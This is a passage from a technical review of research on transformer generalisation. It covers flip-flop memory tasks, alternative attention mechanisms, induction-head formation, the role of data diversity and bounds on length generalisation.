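Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, $M$ is the number of attention heads and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new term. $H$ is the entropy of a head's attention weights, which measures how widely they are spread. The entropy is 6.2 when a head divides its weight equally among 512 positions, 0.69 when it divides it equally between two, and 0 when it puts all its weight on one. Liu and colleagues also tried two other measures of concentration, with values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 30 and schedules that changed $\lambda$ during training.

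Sharpening reduced errors by about an order of magnitude, and together with embedding dropout it gave the best results on sparse strings. It also made the networks easier to interpret. In a sharpened network with six layers and eight heads per layer, Liu and colleagues found a head in the first layer that attended to exactly the latest write at every position, as an ideal solution would. They found no such clean pattern in the ordinary network. Applying the sharpening penalty to the first layer alone also sharpened attention in the later layers.

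The method's weakness is that entropy depends only on how concentrated the weights are, so a head that puts all its weight on the wrong write incurs no penalty. Only $L_{\text{task}}$ can correct this mistake, and that term is close to zero when the mistake affects only strings that rarely occur in training.

In practice, some one-layer networks with sharpened attention attended to an early write and missed a later one, whichever measure of concentration Liu and colleagues used. This error was much more common when half of the training symbols were writes than when a tenth were. Sharpening also penalises some solutions that work, such as spreading attention across every write that stored the right bit.

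Dilution originally motivated sharpening, but the results only partly fit that explanation, because sharpening helped most on sparse strings, which have few competing writes. The sharpening penalty may therefore work partly by changing which solution the network learns. Liu and colleagues found that it also affected the size of the network's weights, and they leave open how it affects the course of training.

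On dense strings, the most helpful change was replacing learned positional encodings with ones that follow a fixed formula. These encodings had no clear benefit on sparse strings. Adjusting the batch size, learning rate and other optimiser settings brought no significant improvement.

The best networks came from an exhaustive search over combinations of dropout, positional encodings and gradually changing sharpening, but even these networks made some errors. Liu and colleagues found it extremely difficult to improve reliably on the baseline for both sparse and dense strings with any single setting.

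To pick the best combination, Liu and colleagues also needed hundreds of thousands of test cases of the rare kinds, which a developer may not have. A developer who can generate those cases can train on them, which works better than regularisation. Regularisation is most attractive when the rare cases are unknown, but then nobody can measure which setting works best.

### What a different attention mechanism achieves

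Changes to the attention mechanism are a useful comparison for the three remedies because they show how much of the remaining error comes from the standard way of computing attention.

In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) built sharp attention into the design by replacing softmax with entmax, which gives low-scoring positions a weight of exactly zero. They tested length generalisation by training four-layer networks on flip-flop strings of up to 64 symbols and evaluating them on much longer ones.

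Changing the position encoding affected accuracy far more than replacing softmax with entmax, which can set attention weights to exactly zero. With rotary encodings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys so that scores depend on distance, accuracy on sparse strings of 512 symbols was 37% with softmax and 64% with entmax. Accuracy could fall below the 50% expected from guessing between 0 and 1 because the networks could also output symbols that are not bits. With ALiBi, both versions stayed at least 99.7% accurate up to about 32,000 symbols.

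This result looks better than anything in the flip-flop study, where ALiBi was among the encodings with no clear benefit on sparse strings, but the two results measure different things. Vasylenko and colleagues reported only the best network from several seeds and learning rates, chosen by its performance on long strings, while Liu and colleagues reported the whole spread of runs. An accuracy of 99.7% would also count as failure by Liu and colleagues' standard, since it means three wrong answers in a thousand.

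#### Threshold Relative Attention

*TRA* describes Threshold Relative Attention, which changes how a head measures distance. The head first discards every position whose score is zero or less, then counts distance only over the positions that remain. If the head has learned to keep only writes, the latest write is at distance 1, the one before it at distance 2, and so on, however many discarded symbols lie between them.

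The head combines this count $n_j$ with the ordinary score $s_j$:

$$
\alpha_j\;\propto\;e^{s_j}\,\delta^{\,n_j}
$$

The number $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is one that the network computes at the reading position. If $m$ writes remain and all have the same score, the latest write receives a share of

$$
\frac{1-\delta}{1-\delta^{m}}\;\ge\;1-\delta
$$

With $\delta=0.01$, the latest write gets at least 99% of the weight, whether the string has 3 writes or 115 and whether the gap is 2 instructions or 200. The mechanism thus reduces rare strings to a case that is common in training. The network can still fail, because it has to learn which positions to keep.

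Its developers trained four-layer networks with four seeds each and compared them with eight other designs. The table gives the percentage of strings answered correctly for six of the nine:

| Mechanism | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| No positional encoding | 0.15 | 99.97 |
| Learned vector for each position | 27.4 | 90.6 |
| RoPE | 100 | 72.8 |
| Forgetting Transformer | 100 | 93.4 |
| Contextual Positional Encoding | 100 | 95.1 |
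| Threshold Relative Attention | 100 | 100 |

The Forgetting Transformer reduces the weight of earlier symbols by a learned factor at every step. Contextual Positional Encoding counts positions according to their content but does not discard any completely. The simpler designs show the same trade-off between sparse and dense strings that Liu and colleagues found. The network without positional encodings was almost perfect on one type of string and failed almost completely on the other.

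Threshold Relative Attention was the only mechanism to score 100% on both, but four perfect runs do not rule out failure in about half of all seeds. In a harder test, the mechanism's developers trained networks on sequences of up to 50 symbols to return the symbol just before or just after the first or last occurrence of a trigger, then tested them on sequences of up to 500. Threshold Relative Attention averaged between 95.6% and 100% on the four instructions. RoPE scored about 99% on first occurrences but below 40% on last ones. Language models show the same asymmetry when asked for first and latest values.

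#### PaTH attention

*PaTH Attention* lets later symbols change the keys of earlier ones. In ordinary attention, the score of position $j$ comes from its key $k_j$ and the query $q_t$ alone. PaTH inserts one matrix for every symbol in between:

$$
\text{score}(t,j)=k_j^{\top}\left(\prod_{s=j+1}^{t}H_s\right)q_t,\qquad H_s=I-\beta_s\,w_s w_s^{\top}
$$

The network computes the direction $w_s$, a vector of length 1, and the strength $\beta_s$ from the symbols. With $\beta_s=1$, the matrix $H_s$ erases the part of a key that lies along $w_s$ and leaves the rest unchanged. If the keys of all writes point in the same direction, a new write can erase that direction and reduce the scores of all earlier writes to zero, while an ignored symbol leaves those scores unchanged. Attention then overwrites the old bit, much as the memory of a recurrent network does.

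A network with one layer and two heads learned this almost perfectly. It made no errors on ordinary or dense strings and got 0.0001% of reads wrong on sparse strings. Under the same conditions, RoPE got 40.3% of sparse reads wrong and the Forgetting Transformer got 36.3% wrong.

The comparison puts the other designs at a greater disadvantage than it appears to. With a single layer, RoPE got 6.9% of reads wrong even on ordinary strings, which the six-layer baseline of Liu and colleagues handled without error. The result shows that PaTH can do in one small layer what standard attention cannot, but it doesn't show how much PaTH would improve on a deeper standard network that has already learned the ordinary strings.

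#### Newer results from 2026

Yuxuan Liu tested First Passage Attention on the flip-flop task using one-layer networks, strings of 256 symbols and 15 seeds. It succeeded with every seed, as did the Forgetting Transformer and two other designs that let later symbols weaken earlier ones, while softmax attention with RoPE always failed. A run counted as a success if its error was at most 0.01, which is far more lenient than requiring no errors.

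The Forgetting Transformer's success is hard to reconcile with its 36.3% error in the PaTH experiment, which also used a single layer. The newer test used shorter strings, and the tuning probably differed. Results for one mechanism evidently depend heavily on the set-up, so rankings across studies are not very reliable. Single-layer RoPE failed in both experiments.

Most of these mechanisms copy recurrent networks' ability to overwrite, but a model with that ability can still make errors, as Mamba 2 does in *The UNDO Flip-Flop*.

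### Do the gains carry over to language modelling?

The developers of all these mechanisms also trained small language models. A common measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the words that actually come next. At the training length, the gains were modest:

- **Threshold Relative Attention:** in models with about 100 million parameters trained on Wikipedia articles, perplexity was 30.0, against 30.1 for RoPE. A design that had failed on sparse flip-flops, the Differential Transformer, did best with 29.5.
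- **PaTH attention:** in models with 760 million parameters, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 18.0, against 19.0 for RoPE. Average accuracy on a set of standard language tests, mostly of common sense, was 54.2%, against 52.7%.
- **First Passage Attention:** a model with 110 million parameters matched the Forgetting Transformer in perplexity.

The differences were much larger on texts longer than those in training. The perplexity of models with Threshold Relative Attention, trained on windows of 128 tokens, kept improving up to 4,096 tokens, while RoPE models deteriorated rapidly. PaTH models trained on 4,096 tokens stayed stable up to about 32,000, but RoPE failed soon after 4,096. First Passage Attention always retrieved a hidden passkey from texts eight times the training length, even when the model kept only about a quarter of its stored keys and values.

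Perplexity is an average over all tokens, however, so rare errors barely affect it. Variable tracking is closer to the flip-flop task. A model reads a series of assignments and has to find every variable with a given value. PaTH did substantially better at this than RoPE and the Forgetting Transformer. This is the best evidence that the flip-flop gain extends to language models, although an average score does not measure how often a model fails on easy cases.

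Flip-flop scores are a poor predictor of retrieval in general. On a test of looking up a number in a long phone book, PaTH scored 0% at 8,000 tokens, twice its training length. The Forgetting Transformer, which had done much worse than PaTH on flip-flops in the same study, scored 17.7%, and a combination of the two mechanisms scored 66.6%. PaTH can erase old keys, which helps when new information replaces old information but not in a phone book, where every entry stays valid.

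Vasylenko and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the opposite direction. Softmax and an adaptive version of entmax performed about equally well on flip-flops when half of the heads used ALiBi and the other half had no positional encoding. But in 420-million-parameter language models with the same encodings, the adaptive version retrieved a hidden passkey 97.4% of the time at eight times the training length, compared with 0.8% for softmax. Flip-flop strings have only a few kinds of symbol to tell apart, whereas the passkey task requires picking one item out of thousands of tokens.

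A new mechanism also has a practical disadvantage, because developers have to build it in from the start or convert an existing model. The PaTH developers converted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished 7-billion-parameter model that uses RoPE. The converted model did better on a test of university-level theorems (21.9% against 18.1%) but worse on competition mathematics (65.4% against 69.1%) and on one of two programming tests (77.4% against 82.3%). Conversion worked better with a model that had not yet had its final stage of training on mathematics and code.

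## Copying across varied distances: when diverse data teaches the rule and not a shortcut

In the flip-flop experiments, adding the rare sequences to the training data removed most of the errors because the network no longer had to extrapolate to them. Diverse data would be more valuable if it led a network to learn the general rule, which would also work on kinds of input absent from training. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, worked out when this happens in a simple copying task.

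Each sequence in this task contains a special token, the trigger, exactly twice. The network has to copy the token that followed the trigger's first appearance. In the sequence k d p ★ m r a d ★, the trigger is ★ and the correct next token is m. The other tokens are random filler.

In every training sequence, the filler before the first trigger is as long as the filler between the answer and the second trigger. This length, ℓ, is 3 in the example. The second trigger is therefore always at position T = 2ℓ + 3, and the answer is at position ℓ + 2, which equals (T + 1)/2.

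As a result, two methods give the right answer on all the training data. An induction head, a type of attention head found in trained language models, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token after it. A positional shortcut ignores the tokens and copies whatever is at position (T + 1)/2. Sequences with unequal stretches of filler, such as k ★ m r a d p s ★, show which method a network has learned. An induction head still copies m, but the shortcut copies a, the token at position 5.

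Training on many filler lengths does not rule out the shortcut, because (T + 1)/2 is the right position for all of them. Unlike the flip-flop mixture, these training data contain no cases where the faulty solution fails. If variety helps here, it must change which of the two solutions training reaches.

### How one training step creates both solutions

Kawata and colleagues analysed a network with one layer and one attention head. The vector at each position has three parts, which record the position number, the token there and the token just before it. The last position, T, gives position s the score

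$$
\text{score}(T,s)=x_s^{\top}\,W\,x_T
$$

where $x_s$ and $x_T$ are the vectors at the two positions. The matrix $W$ works like a table of links between features. A link from "position 9" to "position 5" is part of the shortcut. A link from "the current token is ★" to "the preceding token is ★" is an induction head, because it directs attention to the token that came after an earlier ★.

$W$ and the value matrix, which turns attention's output into a prediction, both start at zero. Each matrix then receives one large gradient step, a change to its weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

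The value matrix changes first. Since all scores are zero, the last position gives every position the same weight, 1/T. The answer always occurs somewhere in the sequence, so the error falls if each token in the input makes that same token more likely as the output. After this step the network assigns higher probability to tokens in the sequence, but it cannot identify the right one.

$W$ changes next. The error now falls if the last position gives more weight to places that carry the answer. These are position ℓ + 2, where the answer stands, and position ℓ + 3, whose vector records the answer as its preceding token. The gradient step strengthens links to whatever these places have in common across the training sequences. If there is only one trigger $w$ and one filler length, the answer always has the same position number and always follows $w$, so both kinds of link grow:

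$$
W\;\propto\;\frac{1}{T(\ell)}\Big[\underbrace{(p_{\ell+2}+p_{\ell+3})\,p_{T(\ell)}^{\top}}_{\text{positional shortcut}}+\underbrace{e'_w\,e_w^{\top}}_{\text{induction head}}\Big]
$$

Here $p_i$ stands for position $i$, $e_w$ for $w$ as the current token and $e'_w$ for $w$ as the preceding token. The formula leaves out some weaker terms and the links between positions and tokens. The factor $1/T(\ell)$ comes from the even starting weights, which give each position less influence in a longer sequence.

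Training on several filler lengths dilutes the positional signal but leaves the induction signal intact. The positional shortcut needs a separate link for each length, connecting position 9 to position 5, position 11 to position 6, and so on. If length ℓ makes up a share $q_\ell$ of the training data, its link has a strength of only $q_\ell/T(\ell)$. The induction head uses the same link at every length, so its strength is the sum of all these terms.

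Unlike adding distances, adding triggers makes the general rule harder to learn. Each trigger needs its own induction link, and with $N$ equally common triggers, each link is useful in only one training sequence out of $N$. The positional links work for any trigger and keep their full strength.

### The max-sum ratio

The outcome depends on whether the strongest positional link beats the induction link. Kawata and colleagues express this with the max-sum ratio. Since $T(\ell)$ is roughly proportional to ℓ, they define it as

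$$
R=\frac{\max_\ell\; q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell\; q_\ell/\ell}
$$

A low $R$ means that no single filler length dominates. If all lengths from 10 to 19 are equally likely, $R$ is 1/10 divided by the sum 1/10 + 1/11 + … + 1/19, or 0.1/0.72. The ratio for some other ranges follows in the same way:

| Equally likely filler lengths | Number of lengths | R |
|---|---|---|
| 10 only | 1 | 1 |
| 10 to 19 | 10 | 0.14 |
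| 10 to 59 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 100 to 109 | 10 | 0.10 |

With $K$ lengths, $R$ is at least $1/K$. The ten lengths from 100 to 109 almost reach this minimum because 1/100 and 1/109 are nearly equal. With the ten lengths from 10 to 19, the shortest counts almost twice as much as the longest, so its positional link stands out. Increasing every length by the same amount therefore lowers $R$ without adding variety in the usual sense.

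According to the main theorem, which assumes unlimited training data, the network copies correctly for every pair of filler lengths that fits into its maximum input length when $R$ is below a lower threshold, and fails on some sequences when $R$ is above an upper threshold. Both thresholds are proportional to $1/N$, which implies that doubling the number of triggers roughly halves the $R$ that the network needs. The theorem does not give the constants, so we cannot use it to determine whether a network with five triggers would succeed at $R=0.14$.

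A second theorem proves the same result for a finite number of training examples. The number that guarantees success grows with the variety of the data. With $K$ equally likely lengths, it grows at least in proportion to $K$, and longer filler raises it further. Fewer examples may also be enough.

#### Short sequences or a low ratio

Suppose there are ten triggers and the target is $R\le 0.1$. If the filler lengths are equally likely and start at 1, they have to extend beyond 12,000, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows slowly. If they start at 10, they only have to extend to 26. So widening the range is an inefficient way to weaken the shortcut when the data contain very short distances.

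Long sequences take more compute, however, because the compute needed for attention grows with the square of their length. Kawata and colleagues calculated which distribution keeps $R$ at or below $1/N$ with the least average compute per sequence. It uses only lengths from 1 to $N$, each with probability proportional to its length. For ten triggers, length 1 has probability 1/55 and length 10 has probability 10/55. The average squared filler length is then 55, compared with 348 when lengths from 10 to 26 are equally likely.

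This calculation is more a guide to the trade-off than a recipe. It leaves out how many sequences training needs, and it sets the unknown constant in the threshold to 1. It also uses lengths of 1 to 3, while the proofs of the theorems assume lengths of at least 4.

### Does ordinary training behave the same way?

Kawata and colleagues first trained the one-layer network on 8,192 examples, with filler lengths drawn from ranges between 3 and 15. The test sequences had the same total lengths as the training sequences but unequal stretches of filler. Accuracy tended to rise as the longest filler length increased, and the network needed a wider range to succeed when there were more triggers.

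The errors also fit the proposed mechanism. When the range of lengths was narrow, the network often copied the token at position (T + 1)/2. Sometimes it copied from the position that is correct for the shortest filler length, regardless of where the second trigger was. The theory predicts this error too, because the gradient step also links the trigger token directly to the answer's usual positions. The link to the leftmost of these is typically the strongest, since the factor $1/T$ is largest for short sequences.

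They then trained all the weights of a three-layer Transformer together over many steps, as is standard. This network had to work out the preceding token for itself. With one trigger and filler lengths between 4 and 40, more variety again brought higher accuracy and fewer positional errors, but the transition was less sharp. Training ended once accuracy on ordinary sequences passed 90%, so the experiment does not show whether further training would have weakened or entrenched the shortcut.

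The theorems rest on strong simplifications. An induction head normally needs two layers, with the first passing on the identity of the preceding token, but the one-layer network receives this information in its input. Its weights also start at zero, and training takes one large step per weight matrix. The analysis therefore explains which solution early training favours, and only the three-layer experiment suggests that this early advantage matters in longer training. The theorem covers sequences longer than those in training, up to a fixed maximum, but neither experiment tested such sequences.

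Natural text has no rule that keeps two stretches of filler equal, so other properties of the data may determine whether induction heads form there. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that their formation depended strongly on how often and how reliably pairs of neighbouring tokens repeat. They could predict when the heads would appear from the batch size and context size, and the number of parameters made no difference.

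### Varying only the distance

The theory of Kawata and colleagues also assumes that each position has its own code, whereas many language models use encodings based on the distance between tokens. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, compared two such encodings, RoPE and ALiBi, with no positional encoding at all. Their networks had eight layers and always processed 256 tokens. Testing used the same positions as training and changed only the distance between a passage and its copy.

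In the copying task, a control token marks the ten random tokens before it as the source. When the control token appears again, the network has to reproduce them. In a selective version, it reproduces only the even numbers, in their original order. The distance between the source and the copy varies independently of position in the sequence, so the network can't locate the source from position alone. It could still learn too narrow a rule, such as looking for the first control token only at distances seen in training.

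All three designs copied accurately at the training distances, which ranged from 15 to 25. At other distances, RoPE did worst and the networks without positional encoding generally did best. The training sequences were as long as the test sequences, so RoPE's errors here cannot be due to the unfamiliar rotation angles that new positions produce, which researchers often use to explain its failures on long inputs.

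This does not justify removing positional encodings in general, because small models without them struggled to copy even at the training distances, and a network of this kind also failed on dense flip-flop strings.

Nevermann and Gros reported the best of five runs for each setting because they wanted to know whether a design can handle new distances at all. Although they found only minor differences between runs, their figures are a poor guide to how reliably training produces a good network.

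Nevermann and Gros also scored each copied token with the correct earlier tokens already in place. In the full copying task, an induction head could then find most of the remaining tokens at any distance by matching the last one or two copied tokens to the source. Accuracy still dropped to a floor at long distances, which suggests that the networks had not learned to do this reliably. Nevermann and Gros suspect that the bottleneck is working out the distance to the previous control token.

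#### More distances, with diminishing returns

To test data diversity, they trained networks on all distances from 0 up to a maximum of 5, 10, 20, 30 or 50. Networks trained on more distances also coped better with distances beyond the maximum. Relative to the range they had trained on, however, the gain shrank. Nevermann and Gros measured this with the ratio

$$
P=\frac{\sum_{d>d_{\max}}\text{accuracy}(d)}{\sum_{d\le d_{\max}}\text{accuracy}(d)}
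$$

which compares total accuracy at new distances with total accuracy at trained ones. The denominator is close to $d_{\max}$, since the networks are nearly perfect within the training range.

The measure therefore depends heavily on the training range. If a network trained up to distance 5 also works at the next 10 distances and then fails, its $P$ is 2. A network trained up to distance 50 that works at the next 40 and then fails has a $P$ of 0.8, although it extrapolates four times as far. A falling $P$ shows that the extrapolation distance grows more slowly than the training range, but the absolute results indicate that training on additional distances still helps.

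The experiment also does not show that diversity alone caused the gain. Whenever the number of distances rose, the longest distance rose too, and each distance had fewer examples because the dataset stayed the same size. Comparing training on every distance up to 50 with training on every tenth distance would keep the range constant. Separating the number of distances from their size is important because both affect the result in the theory of Kawata and colleagues.

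#### When a second task hurts

Another way to add variety is to train on two related tasks at once. Nevermann and Gros trained networks on full copying at distances of 15 to 25 and selective copying at distances of 25 to 35. With ALiBi or no positional encoding, training on both tasks mostly improved accuracy on each at moderately unfamiliar distances but reduced it at more extreme ones. With RoPE, adding the second task mostly made accuracy fall off faster.

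They then moved the training examples for selective copying out to distances of 45 to 55. With ALiBi or no encoding, full copying improved around those distances, even though the network had been trained only on selective copying there. But both tasks got worse around 15 to 25, and full copying became less accurate even at the distances it was trained on. With RoPE, there was little transfer in either direction and no such decline.

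Mixing the tasks left fewer examples of each, which could explain some of the loss in accuracy. Nevermann and Gros argue that a shortage of examples would lower accuracy at every distance, whereas the losses were concentrated at particular distances. They suggest that skills may transfer more easily from the complex task to the simple one, but two tasks are too few to establish that.

### Is it variety or just more data?

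A varied dataset is often also a larger one, so a fair test has to separate the two. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, did this with image classifiers trained to name two properties of an image, such as the colour and shape of an object. Each property had $n$ possible values, and each value appeared in training with only $k$ values of the other property. The test used the remaining combinations. Most of the networks were ResNet-50s, an older convolutional design, but a Transformer did not generalise better.

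With four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy was still 60% to 80% lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. This experiment used $n=3$ and $k=1$, so each colour came with only one shape. A network could name the shape from the colour alone, and no number of further images of the same combinations would contradict this shortcut. The result is weaker evidence about settings where the training data contain some counterexamples.

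At a constant dataset size, accuracy on new combinations rose when the properties had more possible values. It also rose when the training data covered more combinations. However, accuracy passed 90% on most of the datasets only after the networks had trained on more than three quarters of all combinations.

Uselis and colleagues explain this by the way the networks represent images. In the networks that generalised well, the internal vector for a red square was close to the sum of a vector for "red" and a vector for "square". A network with such a representation can derive a new combination from familiar ones:

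$$
\text{red square}=\text{red circle}+\text{blue square}-\text{blue circle}
$$

If the sums are exact and the vectors sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are provably enough to classify all the others. Ordinary training produced nearly additive vectors only when the data were already very diverse. Large pretrained models, including CLIP and DINO, did better than networks trained from scratch, but they also improved when the classifier on their outputs was trained on more combinations.

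#### The same test with sentences

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, ran a comparable test on language. They trained small Transformers to translate English sentences into logical formulas. In the training data, noun phrases like "the cake on the plate" appeared only as objects. They then tested the networks on sentences that used such phrases as subjects, like "The pizza in the oven burned."

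Adding 60% more sentences of the same kinds made no real difference, with accuracy at 2.1% before and 1.7% after. Moisio and colleagues then added new kinds of phrase instead, one after another. Each row below includes the additions in the rows above it, and the figures are averages over 12 seeds:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original kinds of sentence | 1.7% |
| + participle phrases in subjects ("a dog eating a bone") | 6.2% |
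| + participle phrases in objects | 16.8% |
| + adjectives | 26.0% |
| + relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% |
| + plurals | 69.3% |
| + more verb tenses | 73.3% |
| + two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The largest of these datasets was about as big as the enlarged original one, so quantity cannot explain the gain. None of the datasets contained the tested structure. Moisio and colleagues argue that a network has to infer that all noun phrases are interchangeable, and that each new kind of noun phrase that appears in both roles is further evidence. Verb tenses provide no such evidence, and the small gain from them was well within the variation between random seeds.

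Results with participle phrases support this explanation. In a preliminary experiment with the original formula format, adding them only to subjects gave 0.2% accuracy, even though the tested phrases were also in subjects, while adding them to both subjects and objects gave 32.0%. Without examples in objects, little in the data leads the network to treat participle phrases and phrases like "the cake on the plate" as the same kind of thing.

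The final jump to 92.4% is weaker evidence. The artificial phrases, such as "the dog a2 a deck", have the same word order as "the dog on a deck" and differ mainly in the invented connecting word. Their similarity to the tested phrases may have helped more than the number of different kinds of phrase. Results also varied greatly between seeds, with a standard deviation of 18 points after relative clauses were added.

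#### The cost of variety in a fixed amount of data

Moisio and colleagues also built 120 training sets of nearly equal size for a simpler task, in which networks translate commands such as "look left twice" into a series of actions. They separately varied the number of verbs, verb-phrase patterns and larger patterns, and trained 14 networks on each set. Accuracy on a new item rose from 0–3% to 60–90% as the training data included more items of the same type.

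Another type of variety, in verb-phrase patterns, could lower accuracy. One test measured whether networks could use the verb "jump" in longer commands after training on it only in isolation. With 10 additional verbs in the training data, adding 90 verb-phrase patterns raised accuracy from 3% to 14%. With 90 additional verbs, the same patterns lowered it from 93% to 76%. Moisio and colleagues attribute the loss to the fixed size of the data, since more patterns leave fewer examples of each.

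Diversity can also slow learning down. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, trained small language models on 100 "facts", each a fixed pair of tokens, embedded in sequences from ten templates. Each fact appeared in one to nine of the templates, while the overall frequency of facts and templates stayed about the same. They then tested the models on facts in templates where those facts had not appeared before.

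When the position of the facts differed between templates, models trained on each fact in only one or two templates made severe errors. Longer training did not fix this for models trained on the least varied data. After about 3,000 training steps, medium diversity worked best because the most diverse data took longer to learn, but by 16,000 steps the models trained on the most diverse data had caught up. The models in this experiment recalled facts stored in their weights, so their errors are not closed-domain hallucinations, but the problem of separating a rule from the contexts in which it appears is similar.

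When the facts were always at the same positions, low diversity caused only a slight delay. A fixed position was misleading in the copying task of Kawata and colleagues, but it was a useful cue here because it stayed the same in the test. A regularity in the training data is a harmful shortcut if it doesn't hold in later use.

Evidence from fine-tuning pretrained language models is more mixed. In *From Macro to Micro* (2025), some smaller datasets with more varied wording in the responses gave better results than larger, less varied ones. But in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), a model fine-tuned on 50 worked solutions performed about the same whether they covered 10, 25 or 50 different problems. Fifty examples probably draw out methods that a pretrained model already has, so this result does not show how much variety a network needs to learn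 a new rule.

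## How long the training examples must be

In the copying experiments, the test sequences were no longer than the training sequences. Language models often have to handle sequences longer than those they were trained on, because long examples are scarce and training on them takes a lot of compute. Developers need to know how long the training examples must be for a model to work on longer inputs, and whether training on more short examples would be as effective.

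### Training on 15 digits and on 30

An early study of addition suggests that more short examples cannot replace long ones. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) trained T5, a family of Transformers already trained on ordinary text, to add numbers. They put a place-value marker after each digit, so that 832 became 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0. With these markers, models of every size added numbers of up to 60 digits almost perfectly when the training numbers also went up to 60 digits.

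Models did much worse on numbers longer than those they were trained on. After training on numbers of up to 15 digits, models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters all scored zero at 20 digits. After training on up to 30 digits, the 770-million-parameter model got between 20% and 50% of 60-digit sums right. The second test went further beyond the training length, so the length of the training numbers mattered more than how far the test exceeded it.

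More examples of the same lengths did not help with longer sums. The 770-million-parameter model's accuracy on 60-digit sums stayed between 20% and 50% whether it had trained on 100,000, one million or ten million sums of up to 30 digits. After some point, longer training could even lower accuracy at 60 digits while accuracy on the trained lengths stayed at 100%, a sign of overfitting to the training length.

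When trained on numbers of up to 50 digits, the largest model reached 98.8% accuracy on 60-digit numbers. The smaller models scored 44.2% (770 million parameters), 86.2% (220 million) and 0.4% (60 million). These figures are weak evidence of the effect of size, because changing the seed used to generate the training data could change accuracy on longer numbers by 20 to 40 percentage points.

The models unexpectedly skipped digits. In one 60-digit answer, the 770-million-parameter model wrote the first 23 place markers correctly, jumped from 10e38 to 10e27, leaving out ten digits, and then continued correctly to the last digit. Nogueira and colleagues saw the same skipping with other model sizes, dataset sizes and lengths, so the models were losing track of position in the number rather than forgetting a carry.

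The outcome also depends on the network's design, so fifteen digits is not a general threshold. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports that encoder-only Transformers, which process the whole input at once, can add numbers longer than those in training if they use relative position embeddings.

### When a short input can stand in for a long one

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) prove in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* that some finite training length is enough for certain small Transformers. This is not obvious, because two rules could agree on every string of up to 1,000 symbols and differ on some string of 1,001. Their proof relies on the fact that these networks treat any long input almost exactly as they treat some short input.

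One of their test tasks shows how this works. The input is a string of 0s, 1s and 2s. If $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the numbers of 0s and 1s, the correct output is

$$
\sin\left(\omega\,\frac{c_0-c_1}{c_0+c_1}\right)
$$

where $\omega$ is a constant. A string with 3,000 0s, 2,000 1s and 5,000 2s gives $\sin(0.2\,\omega)$, and so does a ten-symbol string with three 0s, two 1s and five 2s. A network with one attention layer and no positional encoding has the same property. Its attention takes a weighted average over the tokens, so the output depends only on their proportions and on the last token.

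Let $f$ be the correct rule and $g$ the trained network. For a long string $x$, we can choose a short string $z$ with the same proportions and the same last token. Then $f(x)=f(z)$ and $g(x)=g(z)$. If training has made $g$ correct on all short strings, then $g(z)=f(z)$, so $g(x)=f(x)$.

The proportions usually match only approximately. A string of $N$ symbols can match a given proportion to within about $1/N$, and the rule above magnifies this mismatch by up to roughly $\omega$. A rule that is more sensitive to small changes in the input therefore needs longer training strings.

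The theorem for one-layer networks also allows positional encodings that repeat with period $\Delta$, and special treatment of the last $\tau$ positions. If $f$ and $g$ agree to within $\varepsilon$ on all strings up to length $N$, they agree to within a constant multiple of $\varepsilon$ on all strings, provided that $N$ is of the order of

$$
\max\left\{2^{p/\gamma},\;\frac{L^2\,\Delta^7\,s^6\,\tau^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}
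$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits of precision, $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and a lower one, $L$ measures the size of the weights, and $s$ is the number of different symbols. On inputs longer than $2^{p/\gamma}$, rounding sets every attention weight to zero except those on the highest-scoring positions. The theorem assumes networks whose attention scores grow with the logarithm of the input length, which prevents the dilution that occurs in ordinary attention.

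These are upper bounds, and the true requirement may be much lower. Under the formula, doubling the period multiplies the bound on string length by 128, but the proof does not show that training strings need to be that much longer.

With two layers, the short string must preserve more than the overall proportions, because the second layer averages over the first layer's results at every position. Izzo and colleagues build the short string by sampling stretches of neighbouring tokens from the long one, and prove that at least one such sample works. The resulting bound on length grows exponentially with the size of some first-layer weights. For a generalised induction head, which predicts the next token from what followed earlier occurrences of the last $k$ tokens, they estimate that a length of about $\varepsilon^{-ck^2}$ is enough, for some constant $c$.

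They also trained one- and two-layer networks on these kinds of tasks. The error levelled off as the test strings grew longer. It levelled off at a lower value when the training strings were longer, and at a higher value when $\omega$, the period, $k$ or the number of symbols was larger. These trends match the direction of the theorems, but the experiments do not test the exponents.

The formula's guarantee applies when training succeeds on every short string. Developers normally measure average error instead, and for that case Izzo and colleagues have to assume that short and long strings are statistically similar. If some symbol appeared only in strings of more than a million tokens, training on shorter strings could not prepare a network for it.

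### Fewer but longer examples

A real training set contains only a sample of the possible strings, so the number of examples matters as well as their length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) derives the trade-off between the two for Transformers of any depth with fixed precision and no positional encoding. Its main analysis replaces ordinary training with an idealised learner that tries random weights until it finds a network that fits every training example.

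Henry and colleagues start their proof from Li and Cotterell's result that such a network can imitate only machines that never return to a state they have left. They construct a machine of this kind that reads a string and tracks whether the trained network and the correct rule have given different outputs. Each symbol either leaves the machine in its current state or moves it forward to a new one. After at most $C$ forward moves, the machine reaches a final state, where the network and the rule have either already disagreed or never will.

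A string with fewer than $C$ symbols may end before the machine reaches the state where a wrong rule and the correct one disagree. If all the training strings are that short, a wrong rule may fit every one, and adding more strings of the same length cannot expose it.

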